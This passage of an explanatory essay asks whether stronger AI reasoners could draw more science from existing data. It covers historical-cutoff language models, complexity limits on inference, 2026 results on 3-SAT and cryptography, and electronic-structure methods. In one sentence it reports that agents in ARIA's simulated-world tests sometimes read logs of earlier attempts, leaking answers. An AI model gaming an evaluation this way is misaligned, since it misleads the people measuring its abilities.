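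In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest of these models, talkie-1930, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. That text covers the period when both theories of relativity were published, so the model can't be used for Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues propose later targets, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they report no rediscovery so far. They also tested whether models of this kind could learn to program from a few examples, and the models solved only very simple problems. In the best example, talkie turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

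TypewriterLM, built by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026), has the most suitable cutoff for general relativity. They have not tested it on relativity, but they compared the historical models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | ARC-Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
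| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on questions for schoolchildren, partly because of their modern wording and topics. Even so, a model this weak has no realistic chance of deriving the field equations, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether the data of 1900 were enough. Einstein already showed that the data of 1915 were enough for a sufficiently good physicist.

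### Leaks from the future

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge keeps getting into the training text. Levine and colleagues filtered their documents for anachronisms, yet talkie-1930 can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could list the laws of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Such material can get in through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or through wrong dates in library catalogues.

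Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their sources. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both facts appear in series that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards, and the catalogue dated every volume to the year its series began. When tested on more than a thousand events after the cutoff, the instruction-tuned model showed some specific knowledge of at most 0.6%.

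That rate is low for studying history, but perhaps not low enough for testing discovery. If one part in 100,000 of TypewriterLM's text came from later years, that would be 540,000 tokens, or several books' worth, and one physics textbook could contain the whole answer. Later knowledge can also leak in when a model is trained to hold a conversation. Hla used answers written by modern AI models, and Levine and colleagues had a modern model judge talkie's replies. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this by building every answer from words in a historical source.

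### Why disguising the problem does not work

It would be much easier to take a strong modern model and hide which discovery the question is about. In October 2026, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reported a small test of this approach. An open-weight model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the existing description. It made twelve attempts at each of three historical episodes and two invented ones. With the real names included, the model was right 87% of the time. With the names replaced, it was right 48% of the time when the prompt included how well each theory fitted the data, and 53% when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%.

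This looks like recall rather than judgement, though changing names can also lower a model's accuracy in ordinary arithmetic, and a frontier model might do better. The model chose Einstein's theory over Lorentz's ether every time, even without names, because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory. Anyone who asks a modern model to rediscover relativity will have the same problem, since the clues include equations that appear in thousands of textbooks.

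Testing models on invented physics avoids this difficulty. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes placing frontier models in five simulated worlds whose hidden laws differ from Earth's. Success rose sharply in the six months before the June report, though unevenly across models and subjects. These results are better evidence of current ability than those from the historical models. However, the systems could run experiments, so the test doesn't show what they could have inferred from a fixed set of data. ARIA also found that information leaked even in these worlds, because agents sometimes looked through the logs of earlier attempts when they could see them.

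### What a decisive test would need

A convincing version of Hassabis's test needs a model that is about as capable as today's best but has no knowledge from after its cutoff date. There may not be enough good old text to train one by the usual methods. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Much of that text is in poor condition. In their experiments, models trained on the output of conventional text-recognition software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer recognition software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

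Reinforcement learning might partly compensate for training a model only on historical text, though nobody knows by how much. A proof checker can reward the model for correct mathematics without showing it any modern physics, as long as the problems themselves don't contain the later theory.

The text must also contain the right physics. Luo and colleagues used only English sources, and Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of their tokens. Einstein, Minkowski and Eötvös published their main results in German, and the standard account of tensor calculus appeared in French. A model without these papers would lack some of the evidence that Einstein had, however good its reasoning. It would also need accurate equations and tables of planetary observations. The software garbles even the text of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, so it is unlikely to have preserved them.

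The instructions should not point to the answer. Mentioning Einstein's elevator would reveal which of many thought experiments matters, and asking for a geometric explanation of Mercury's orbit would reveal what kind of theory to look for. The organisers should define success beforehand, with criteria such as field equations equivalent to Einstein's, Mercury's unexplained precession of 43 arcseconds per century derived without a fitted constant, and a prediction that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. They should also count the wrong theories that the model proposes with equal confidence. If it produces a thousand theories and an examiner picks out general relativity, the examiner has supplied about ten bits of the answer.

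Changing the data would help to separate inference from leakage. The organisers could train a second model on the same texts, but with Mercury's anomaly changed to the −7 arcseconds that Nordström's theory predicts. A model that reasons from the evidence should then shift towards Nordström's theory. If it still favours general relativity, it has probably seen the answer, or its prior is so strong that the measurement hardly matters. Removing the Mercury data or the work of Eötvös would show how much each observation contributes, and so how much data the discovery required.

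## Can the right explanation be computed from the data?

A mathematical mistake delayed Einstein and Grossmann by about two years. In other problems, the data determine the answer, but no physical reasoner could finish searching for it. Bayes' rule ignores the difficulty of this search because it assumes that the reasoner already knows everything each hypothesis implies, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the time a calculation takes bears on both logical omniscience and Hume's problem of how past observations can justify predictions.

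### A key that two blocks of text determine

Encryption is the clearest case. The cipher AES-128 encrypts text in 128-bit blocks with a 128-bit key. If a codebreaker has one block and its encrypted version, each wrong key has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of giving the right output. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, so about one wrong key should match by chance. A second known block cuts the expected number of wrong matches to 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The two blocks and their encrypted versions total 64 bytes, which is enough data to determine the key almost beyond doubt.

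Even at 10¹⁸ keys a second, a full search would take about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

If a reasoner could check each digit of the key separately, it could rule out half of the remaining keys with each step and would need only 128 steps. Cipher designers work to prevent this. In a good cipher, changing one digit of the key changes about half of the digits of the output, so a key with 127 correct digits looks as wrong as a random one. The evidence rules out nearly every key, but the reasoner still has to try them one at a time to find the one that fits.

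### Why Bayesian inference is hard in general

The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that lists its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values.

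We can see why inference is hard by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. To build the network, give each of the n variables a 50% chance of being true. Add a node for each clause that is true when the clause holds, and a final node Y that is true when all of them hold. Then

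P(Y is true) = (number of solutions) / 2ⁿ.

With three variables and the clauses "a or b or c" and "not a, or not b, or not c", each clause excludes one of the eight assignments, so P(Y) is 6/8. An algorithm that could always calculate P(Y) exactly could also be used to tell whether a puzzle has any solution, because it has one exactly when P(Y) is above zero.

An approximate answer would often be good enough for science, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteed approximation is NP-hard too. This holds even if the estimate of a conditional probability may be wrong by any amount below one half. To see why, suppose we had an algorithm that made such estimates. We use it to estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that Y is true. If the estimate is at least 50%, the real probability must be above zero, so at least one solution has that variable true,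 and we fix it as true. Otherwise we fix it as false. We then repeat this for the next variable. After n estimates we have a complete solution, if the puzzle has one.

Random sampling fails here because it takes too many attempts. If a puzzle has 100 binary variables and one solution, a program that generates random assignments and keeps those that satisfy Y would need about 10³⁰ attempts to find it. A scientist who can simulate a theory but can't work backwards from the result has the same trouble finding the settings that reproduce a detailed observation.

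These theorems concern the hardest networks. Exact inference is fast in a network shaped like a tree. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that approximate inference is fast when no conditional probability is close to zero and scientists have observed only a few of the variables.

If P equaled NP, and the algorithm for solving NP problems were practical, existing data would become far more useful. In a 2009 survey, quoted by cplxphil (2009) in *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that learning would be easy because "we simply find the smallest program consistent with the data". This is close to Solomonoff induction with a time limit on each program. A computer can run a short, fast program and check whether it reproduces the data, so the search for one belongs to NP.

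However, the answer to P versus NP may matter less to scientists than this suggests. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. P could also differ from NP while existing solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

### Planted cliques

Problems can also be hard in typical cases. The standard example involves cliques, groups of people who are all friends with each other. Take n people and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether they are friends. Then secretly choose k people and make them all friends with each other. The task is to find this planted clique from the list of friendships.

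For very large n, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 2 log₂ n members. For a million people, a more exact calculation gives about 33. The expected number of chance cliques of 50 people is about 10⁻¹³³, so a planted clique of that size is unmistakable to anyone who can examine every group.

Fast algorithms have to use weaker evidence. An ordinary person in this network has about 500,000 friends, give or take 500. Each member of a planted clique of 50 has only about 25 extra friends, too few to notice amid that variation. Better algorithms combine these small excesses across the whole network, but the classic ones need a clique of roughly √n people.

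| Size of planted clique among a million people | Can anyone find it? |
|---|---|
| Up to about 33 | No, because chance produces cliques of the same size |
| About 35 to 600 | Yes with unlimited computation, but the classic fast algorithms fail |
| Above about 600 | Yes, with a fast algorithm that Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari published in 2015 |
| Above about 10,000 | Yes, by counting each person's friends |

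If someone correctly guesses eight members of the clique of 50, only about 3,900 outsiders are friends with all eight, few enough that the other 42 members can just about be found among them. But by a rough count, finding eight correct members would take about 10³³ operations, or tens of millions of years at 10¹⁸ operations a second. Researchers have shown that several broad families of algorithms fail on cliques much smaller than √n. They have not shown that every fast algorithm fails, and a proof of that would also prove that P differs from NP.

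Scientists face a similar gap when they look for a few variables, such as genes, that vary together among many others. Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed in 2013 that any fast method that came close to the statistical limit for this task could also find planted cliques that researchers believe no fast method can find. The known fast methods need roughly k times as many samples as unlimited computation would to find a pattern of k variables, so a pattern of 100 genes could require 100 times as many patients.

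### When new data replace computation

A researcher who lacks the computing power to find an answer may be able to collect more data instead. Suppose someone could repeat the friendship survey, with the same planted clique of 50 and fresh coin tosses for every other pair. After twenty surveys, a typical outsider would have about one friendship that appeared in every survey, while each clique member would have at least 49. Counting these friendships would be enough to find the clique. The first survey already determined the answer, but finding it from that survey alone would take tens of millions of years of computing.

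Codebreakers do something similar. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed in 1999 that they could recover a chip's encryption key by measuring the power the chip draws while it encrypts. On an unprotected chip running AES-128, these measurements let an attacker test each of the key's 16 bytes separately, which takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸.

A new experiment can be worth doing even when existing data are enough for an ideal reasoner, because it makes the answer easy to compute. A stronger reasoner would need fewer such experiments, but it would still benefit from some.

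### Why hardness proofs did not stop protein structure prediction

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, a full search would take more than 10²⁷ years. Real chains of this length usually fold in microseconds to minutes. This contrast is known as Levinthal's paradox.

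Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search at random. If each amino acid stayed in the right position once it got there, the chain would need only a few hundred tries, much as a combination lock is easy to open if each wheel clicks at the right number. Real amino acids don't lock into place so firmly, but in 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated that a small energy penalty for wrong positions, a few times the energy of thermal motion, would be enough to cut the folding time to a realistic length.

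Meanwhile, computer scientists studied whether an algorithm could always find the best fold efficiently. In 1993, Ron Unger and John Moult proved that finding the lowest-energy shape in a simplified model is NP-hard. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same for an even simpler model, which treats the protein as a string of beads on a cubic grid. Some beads are oily and others are attracted to water, and the best fold has the most contacts between oily beads. Berger and Leighton's proof converts a packing puzzle, in which items of various sizes must fit into boxes, into a sequence of beads that folds perfectly only if the items fit.

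A protein chain that took years to fold would be useless to a cell, and it would probably clump with other chains or be broken down first. Natural selection therefore removed the hardest cases, such as sequences that encode packing puzzles. The theorems also concern the exact energy minimum, which some proteins never reach. The bacterial enzyme alpha-lytic protease, for example, works in a shape that is less stable than its unfolded state, and a high energy barrier keeps it there.

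AlphaFold can predict the structures of most natural proteins even if it fails on an artificial sequence built to encode a packing puzzle. NP-hardness is a result about the worst cases, so critics were wrong to cite it as a reason to expect failure on typical ones.

The example doesn't extend to every scientific problem. A protein starts as a loose chain and ends as a folded one, and biologists want to predict in that same direction, so a simulation that follows the chain must eventually reach the answer. With steps of two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), simulating a fold that takes one second needs 5 × 10¹⁴ steps. That is a very large amount of computation, but it would take nowhere near 10²⁷ years.

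Scientists more often want to infer causes from effects, which can be slow even when the natural process that produced the effects is fast. A chip encrypts a block in less than a microsecond, but recovering the key by search would take 10¹³ years. Computer scientists use the term "one-way function" for a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers try to remove every regularity that would help a codebreaker, whereas natural processes aren't designed to be hard to reverse. Most scientific problems are therefore probably easier than breaking a good cipher, though nobody can say by how much.

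### The 2026 results on 3-SAT

An NP-hardness proof shows that a problem is at least as hard as certain others, but not how long it takes to solve, so researchers who wanted definite figures relied on stronger, unproven assumptions. The best known of these is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In August 2026 the fastest known algorithm took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, so each added variable increased the time by about 31%.

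AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, which solves 3-SAT in about

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. The algorithm also counts the solutions, so it can calculate P(Y) exactly in the network described earlier. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal Claude models had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Both results come with proofs in Lean. By late November there was a simpler refutation, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

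These algorithms do not yet help solve real puzzles. Even if C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, OpenAI's formula beats 1.307ⁿ only for puzzles with more than about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The actual threshold is higher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

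The refutation also doesn't give faster algorithms for most other hard problems. Computational Complexity notes that it doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms take about 2ⁿ steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed ETH or a stronger version of it, so they are no longer supported, though their conclusions may still be true. NP-hardness proofs don't depend on ETH, so the theorems about Bayesian networks and protein folding still hold.

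Expert opinion about unproved assumptions has been only partly reliable. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in the strong version of ETH or in the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard even to solve approximately. He thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove either soon. Ten years later, AI disproved the strong version of ETH and proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was among 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on October 6. AI has therefore confirmed that some problems are hard and found ways around the difficulty of others. It solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, and none of the results brought P versus NP closer to a solution.

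In December Fortnow still believed that P differs from NP and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a human or a machine. He compared using language models on the question to getting cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the moon. One reader replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months or days, and that few people could be so confident about what mathematicians would fail to prove in centuries. This is a good point, particularly after October. But a proof that P differs from NP would confirm the computational objection, so faster mathematics would not necessarily support the view that existing data are enough.

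### Weaknesses in cryptography

The cryptography that protects the internet also depends on unproved assumptions. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

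Those standards replace methods for exchanging keys and signing documents, so the weaknesses are probably in such methods rather than in block ciphers like AES. The announcement gives no evidence that anyone can recover an AES key from two blocks. But it shows that experts can use a system for years without noticing that its secrets are less well hidden than they believe. Finding the weaknesses required mathematical insight but no new measurements.

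In a separate set of papers, Anthropic described quantum algorithms for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some post-quantum cryptography standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure because they are more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks ignore this structure and treat these lattices like ordinary ones. The new algorithms exploit the structure, but only when the lattice's size parameter is extremely large. The standards use 256, 512 or 1,024, which is far too small for the attack to work. Cryptographers are now studying whether anyone can improve the attack.

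Decades of failed attacks are evidence that a problem is hard, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attackers were to find a shortcut. Suppose the prior probability that a shortcut exists is 50%. If human experts had a 90% chance of finding it, their failure lowers the probability to 9%. If they had only a 50% chance, the probability is still 33%. If an AI with an 80% chance of finding any existing shortcut then also fails, the probability drops from 33% to 9%. These figures are invented, but they show why the 2026 results should make people less confident that a problem is hard when only humans have tested it. They also show why people should be more confident that a problem is hard after strong AI has failed to solve it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes from the episode that organisations are better prepared if they can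 switch algorithms quickly than if they rely on any single one.

### How much can a limited observer learn?

Solomonoff's error bound ignores computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that includes a time limit. Given data X and a limit of T steps, they look for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. When the sum of the two terms is minimized, the first is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure an observer with this time limit can extract. The second is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that observer.

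Suppose a secure generator expands a 128-bit seed into a million binary digits. If the generator takes 2,000 bits to describe, an ideal reasoner predicting the digits one by one would make at most about 2,100 wrong guesses. A reasoner with feasible computing power would do little better than chance, making about 500,000. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of such a generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no structure for any observer limited to polynomial time. Their theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which requires one-way functions. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP.

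Giving the observer more time never increases the sum of the two terms, so a stronger reasoner can only do as well or better. But a limited observer may need more structure than an unlimited one. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules update a grid of cells. An unlimited observer can predict everything by running the rules, but a limited one does better to learn about the objects that emerge, such as "gliders" that move across the grid, and how they interact. Chemists likewise learn about molecules and reactions because they can't calculate the motion of every electron.

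A small amount of information can make all this learning unnecessary. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from the simulated prices, but if it also receives the simulator's code, there may be almost nothing left to learn from them. Investors in a real market have no such code, so even if the market is partly deterministic, they have to discover its regularities with the computing power they have.

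Computation can also produce useful knowledge without new data. Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In the traditional theory, it gained almost no information, because its strategies follow from the rules and a short training algorithm. Yet those strategies are very useful to a player with limited time. Scientists could similarly benefit from working out more of what established theories imply. But AlphaZero started with the exact rules of its games, and self-play could not have tested whether those rules were right.

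## Can known laws replace measurement?

Chemists and materials scientists already know the basic laws of their fields, as AlphaZero knew the rules of its games. In 1926, Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs electrons in ordinary matter. Three years later, Paul Dirac wrote that physicists completely knew the laws behind all of chemistry, but that the equations were much too complicated to solve. If a stronger reasoner could solve them, it could calculate the properties of a new material instead of making and measuring it.

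titotal tested this idea in a second essay from 2023. The example is the band gap. Electrons in a crystal can only have energies within certain ranges, or bands, and the band gap is the forbidden range between the highest filled band and the lowest empty one. Its width, in electronvolts (eV), determines the colour of an LED, the light that a solar cell can absorb and whether a material is useful for transistors. Silicon has a gap of 1.1 eV and diamond one of 5.5 eV. titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the gap of an arbitrary new crystal to within 1%, given only its structure and composition.

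### Why nobody solves the equation directly

For electrons moving around fixed nuclei, the Schrödinger equation is HΨ = EΨ, where E is the energy and, in suitable units,

H = −½ Σᵢ ∇ᵢ² + Σᵢ V(rᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ 1/|rᵢ − rⱼ|.

The terms describe the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei and the repulsion between each pair of electrons. Because of the repulsion, we can't solve the equation for one electron at a time, and the wavefunction Ψ needs a separate value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

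If a computer divides space into K points in each dimension, one electron has K³ possible positions and N electrons have K³ᴺ arrangements. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With only 10 points per dimension, their wavefunction has 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are identical, so many of these values repeat apart from their sign, but removing the repeats still leaves about 10⁶². titotal also says a unit cell of titanium dioxide has 1,000 electrons, but a unit cell of rutile, the most common form, has 76, which would need 10²²⁸ values on the same grid.

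The equation and the crystal structure are therefore enough in principle to determine the band gap of an ideal crystal. To calculate the band gap from them in practice, physicists have to avoid calculating the full wavefunction.

### Cheaper approximations

The most popular way to do this is density functional theory (DFT). In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a system depends only on its electron density, the average number of electrons at each point. In the salt example, the density is 1,000 values instead of 10⁸⁴. A DFT program solves for each electron separately in an average field, recalculates the density, and repeats until the field and the density agree. The difficulty is now in one term, the exchange–correlation functional, which accounts for how electrons avoid each other, because nobody knows a usable exact formula for it.

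The simplest substitute, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform electron gas of the same density. titotal reports that LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. The more accurate GW method calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron, including how the other electrons rearrange in response.

The computing time for LDA grows as N³, where N is the number of electron orbitals, because a program has to compare every pair of orbitals and the description of each orbital also grows with N. The computing time for GW grows as N⁴. titotal assumes that an LDA calculation with 100 valence electrons (the outer electrons, which take part in bonding) takes one minute on a 128-core machine, and that the two methods differ only in their scaling.

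| Valence electrons | Time with LDA | Time with GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Even GW misses the 1% target. In a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, a fast version was sometimes wrong by 20% or more. The full version was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, one of the simplest crystals. titotal concludes that no method available in 2023 could guarantee an error of 1% or less for every material, however long it ran.

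The N³ and N⁴ in the table describe particular algorithms and are not fixed limits on the problem. In most materials, distant atoms have little effect on each other's electrons. Programs that exploit this can run DFT in computing time that grows only in proportion to N, and by 2010 one had handled more than two million atoms of silicon.

### Band gaps since 2023

Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared four versions of GW with two of the best density functionals. These are their average errors on the 94 solids for which they had results from every method:

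| Method | Average error (eV) |
|---|---|
| HSE06, a density functional | 0.82 |
| mBJ, a cheaper density functional | 0.58 |
| One-shot GW with simplified screening | 0.57 |
| One-shot GW with full screening | 0.31 |
| Self-consistent GW | 0.60 |
| Self-consistent GW with further corrections | 0.30 |

The simplest GW calculation is hardly more accurate than mBJ, which takes far less computation. The most advanced version is about twice as accurate, but Großmann and colleagues got it to run successfully for only 101 of the 171 crystals they tried, none with more than six atoms in its unit cell. It gives diamond a gap of 5.64 eV, within 3% of the measured value. They note that this agreement is partly luck, because the calculation ignores atomic vibrations, which reduce diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV, and another error happens to cancel most of the effect of leaving them out.

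The best calculations are now accurate enough to identify doubtful measurements. For beryllium selenide, the benchmark listed a measured gap of 5.5 eV, while the calculation gave 3.98 eV. An X-ray experiment had found 3.8 ± 0.2 eV, and the 5.5 eV figure was probably the energy of a different transition. For barium oxide, the benchmark listed 4.8 eV, while the calculation gave 4.07 eV, and two older measurements near 4.1 eV support the calculation.

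Progress in reducing computation has been more striking. In *Band edges and d levels approaching GW accuracy at semilocal cost*, Nagai, Iwase and Shinagawa (2026) derive a correction from a simple physical model of what ordinary functionals leave out. It typically adds 20–40% to the computation needed for a fast DFT calculation. On 454 solids, the corrected functional has an average error of 0.44 eV, compared with 0.77 eV without the correction. It is more accurate than simple GW but less accurate than the best versions of GW. They fitted none of the correction's coefficients to measured gaps, but they chose some of its rules after looking at the test results.

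The method is fast enough for Nagai and colleagues to calculate gaps that were previously out of reach. In halide perovskites, a promising family of solar-cell materials, the atoms move so much at room temperature that a gap calculated for the ideal crystal is wrong by 0.5 to 1.1 eV. They averaged over simulated snapshots of the moving atoms and matched the measured gaps of 11 compositions to within 0.05 eV on average. Some of that agreement must be chance, since they put the uncertainty of their procedure at 0.1 to 0.3 eV. The calculation for one 40-atom snapshot took 59 minutes, while HSE06 had not finished its first step after 63 minutes.

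Machine learning can produce similar gains. In *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026) trained a single correction for two of the most common functionals and came close to GW accuracy.

None of these results meets titotal's target. One per cent of silicon's band gap is 0.011 eV, and the lowest average error in the table is nearly thirty times as large.

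### Learned density functionals

A more ambitious approach is to learn the exchange–correlation functional itself. DeepMind tried this in 2021 with a functional called DM21. *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, titotal's later report from a conference of about 250 specialists, describes another group's test of DM21 on a wider set of materials. DM21 was fairly accurate for about 70% of them, but for the rest the calculation never converged on an answer. A colleague of titotal's doubted that any learned functional would be smooth enough to avoid this problem.

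In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Microsoft's Skala, a small neural network, on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they calculated with wavefunction methods that take a lot of computing time. On a standard set of chemistry problems, Skala's overall error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), against 3.2 for the best conventional functional they compared, whose computing time grows faster with the size of the molecule. Chemists usually want errors below 1 kcal/mol. Skala reaches that accuracy when predicting the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, provided the molecules' electrons are in a fairly simple state. Its accuracy improved as the team added more varied training data.

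Skala was trained on molecules and single atoms, so crystals are a fair test of whether it generalizes. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, found an average band-gap error of 0.43 eV on 15 solids, about the same as HSE06 and much better than the usual fast functionals. But when they used Skala to calculate the spacing of the atoms in ten crystals, the results were too small for all ten. They suspect this is partly because the training data included no crystals.

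Skala is an example of how computation can replace some measurements. Researchers use a lot of computing time to calculate accurate answers for small systems, then train a faster model on the results. Learned force fields work in a similar way. They predict the forces between atoms without recalculating the behavior of the electrons each time, and titotal quotes a review according to which some simulations that needed supercomputers can now run on laptops. These models inherit any errors in the calculations they learn from, so they mostly improve speed rather than accuracy.

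### Neural-network wavefunctions

Neural networks can also represent the wavefunction directly, with a few million parameters instead of an astronomically long list of values. They need no training data. By the variational principle, any trial wavefunction has an average energy at or above the true lowest energy, so the better of two attempts is the one with the lower energy. A program can calculate that energy from the equation and keep adjusting the network to lower it.

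In *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation*, Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025) used this method to get nearly exact energies for molecules of up to 12 atoms. For benzene, making the network four times larger halved the error. They also calculated quantities that are hard to measure. Cyclobutadiene, an unstable ring of four carbon atoms, can switch between two rectangular shapes, and experiments had only shown that this takes between 1.6 and 10 kcal/mol. Their calculation gave 9.2 kcal/mol, and two unrelated methods agreed to within 0.3 kcal/mol.

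The computation needed to keep this accuracy grows roughly as N⁵·², where N is the number of electrons, so doubling N multiplies it by about 37. Going from benzene's 42 electrons to 1,000 would multiply it by about 14 million. Researchers are trying to reduce this by reusing trained networks. According to *Position* (2026), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, one group trained a network for large blocks of a solid with a fiftieth of the computation by starting from one trained on small blocks. *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions* (2025) describes Orbformer, a single network that learns many molecules at once and then needs only fine-tuning for new ones. But *Neural network backflow for ab-initio solid calculations* (2026) still calls applications of neural wavefunctions to real solids "remarkably sparse".

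### A standard target for quantum computers

A quantum computer stores a wavefunction naturally, since the state of n quantum bits, or qubits, has 2ⁿ components. The usual example of a molecule that would need a quantum computer is the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The standard model of this cluster has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to place the electrons, and the model would take 152 qubits.

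Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the model's lowest energy on ordinary computers. An earlier attempt had been off by about 63 kcal/mol, and they put their own uncertainty at about 1 kcal/mol. They realised that the cluster has many competing states that are each fairly simple, rather than one very complicated state, so they could rank the candidates with fast methods and use more demanding ones only on the best. The estimate relies on extrapolation, since the lowest energy they calculated with a strict guarantee is 8.8 kcal/mol higher. The method also isn't accurate enough to determine which of several arrangements of the electrons' spins has the lowest energy.

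In this case, a better idea was enough for a task that people had expected to need a new kind of computer. Nearly all of those 4 × 10³⁵ configurations turned out not to matter, which shows that arguments from the size of a search space can mislead.

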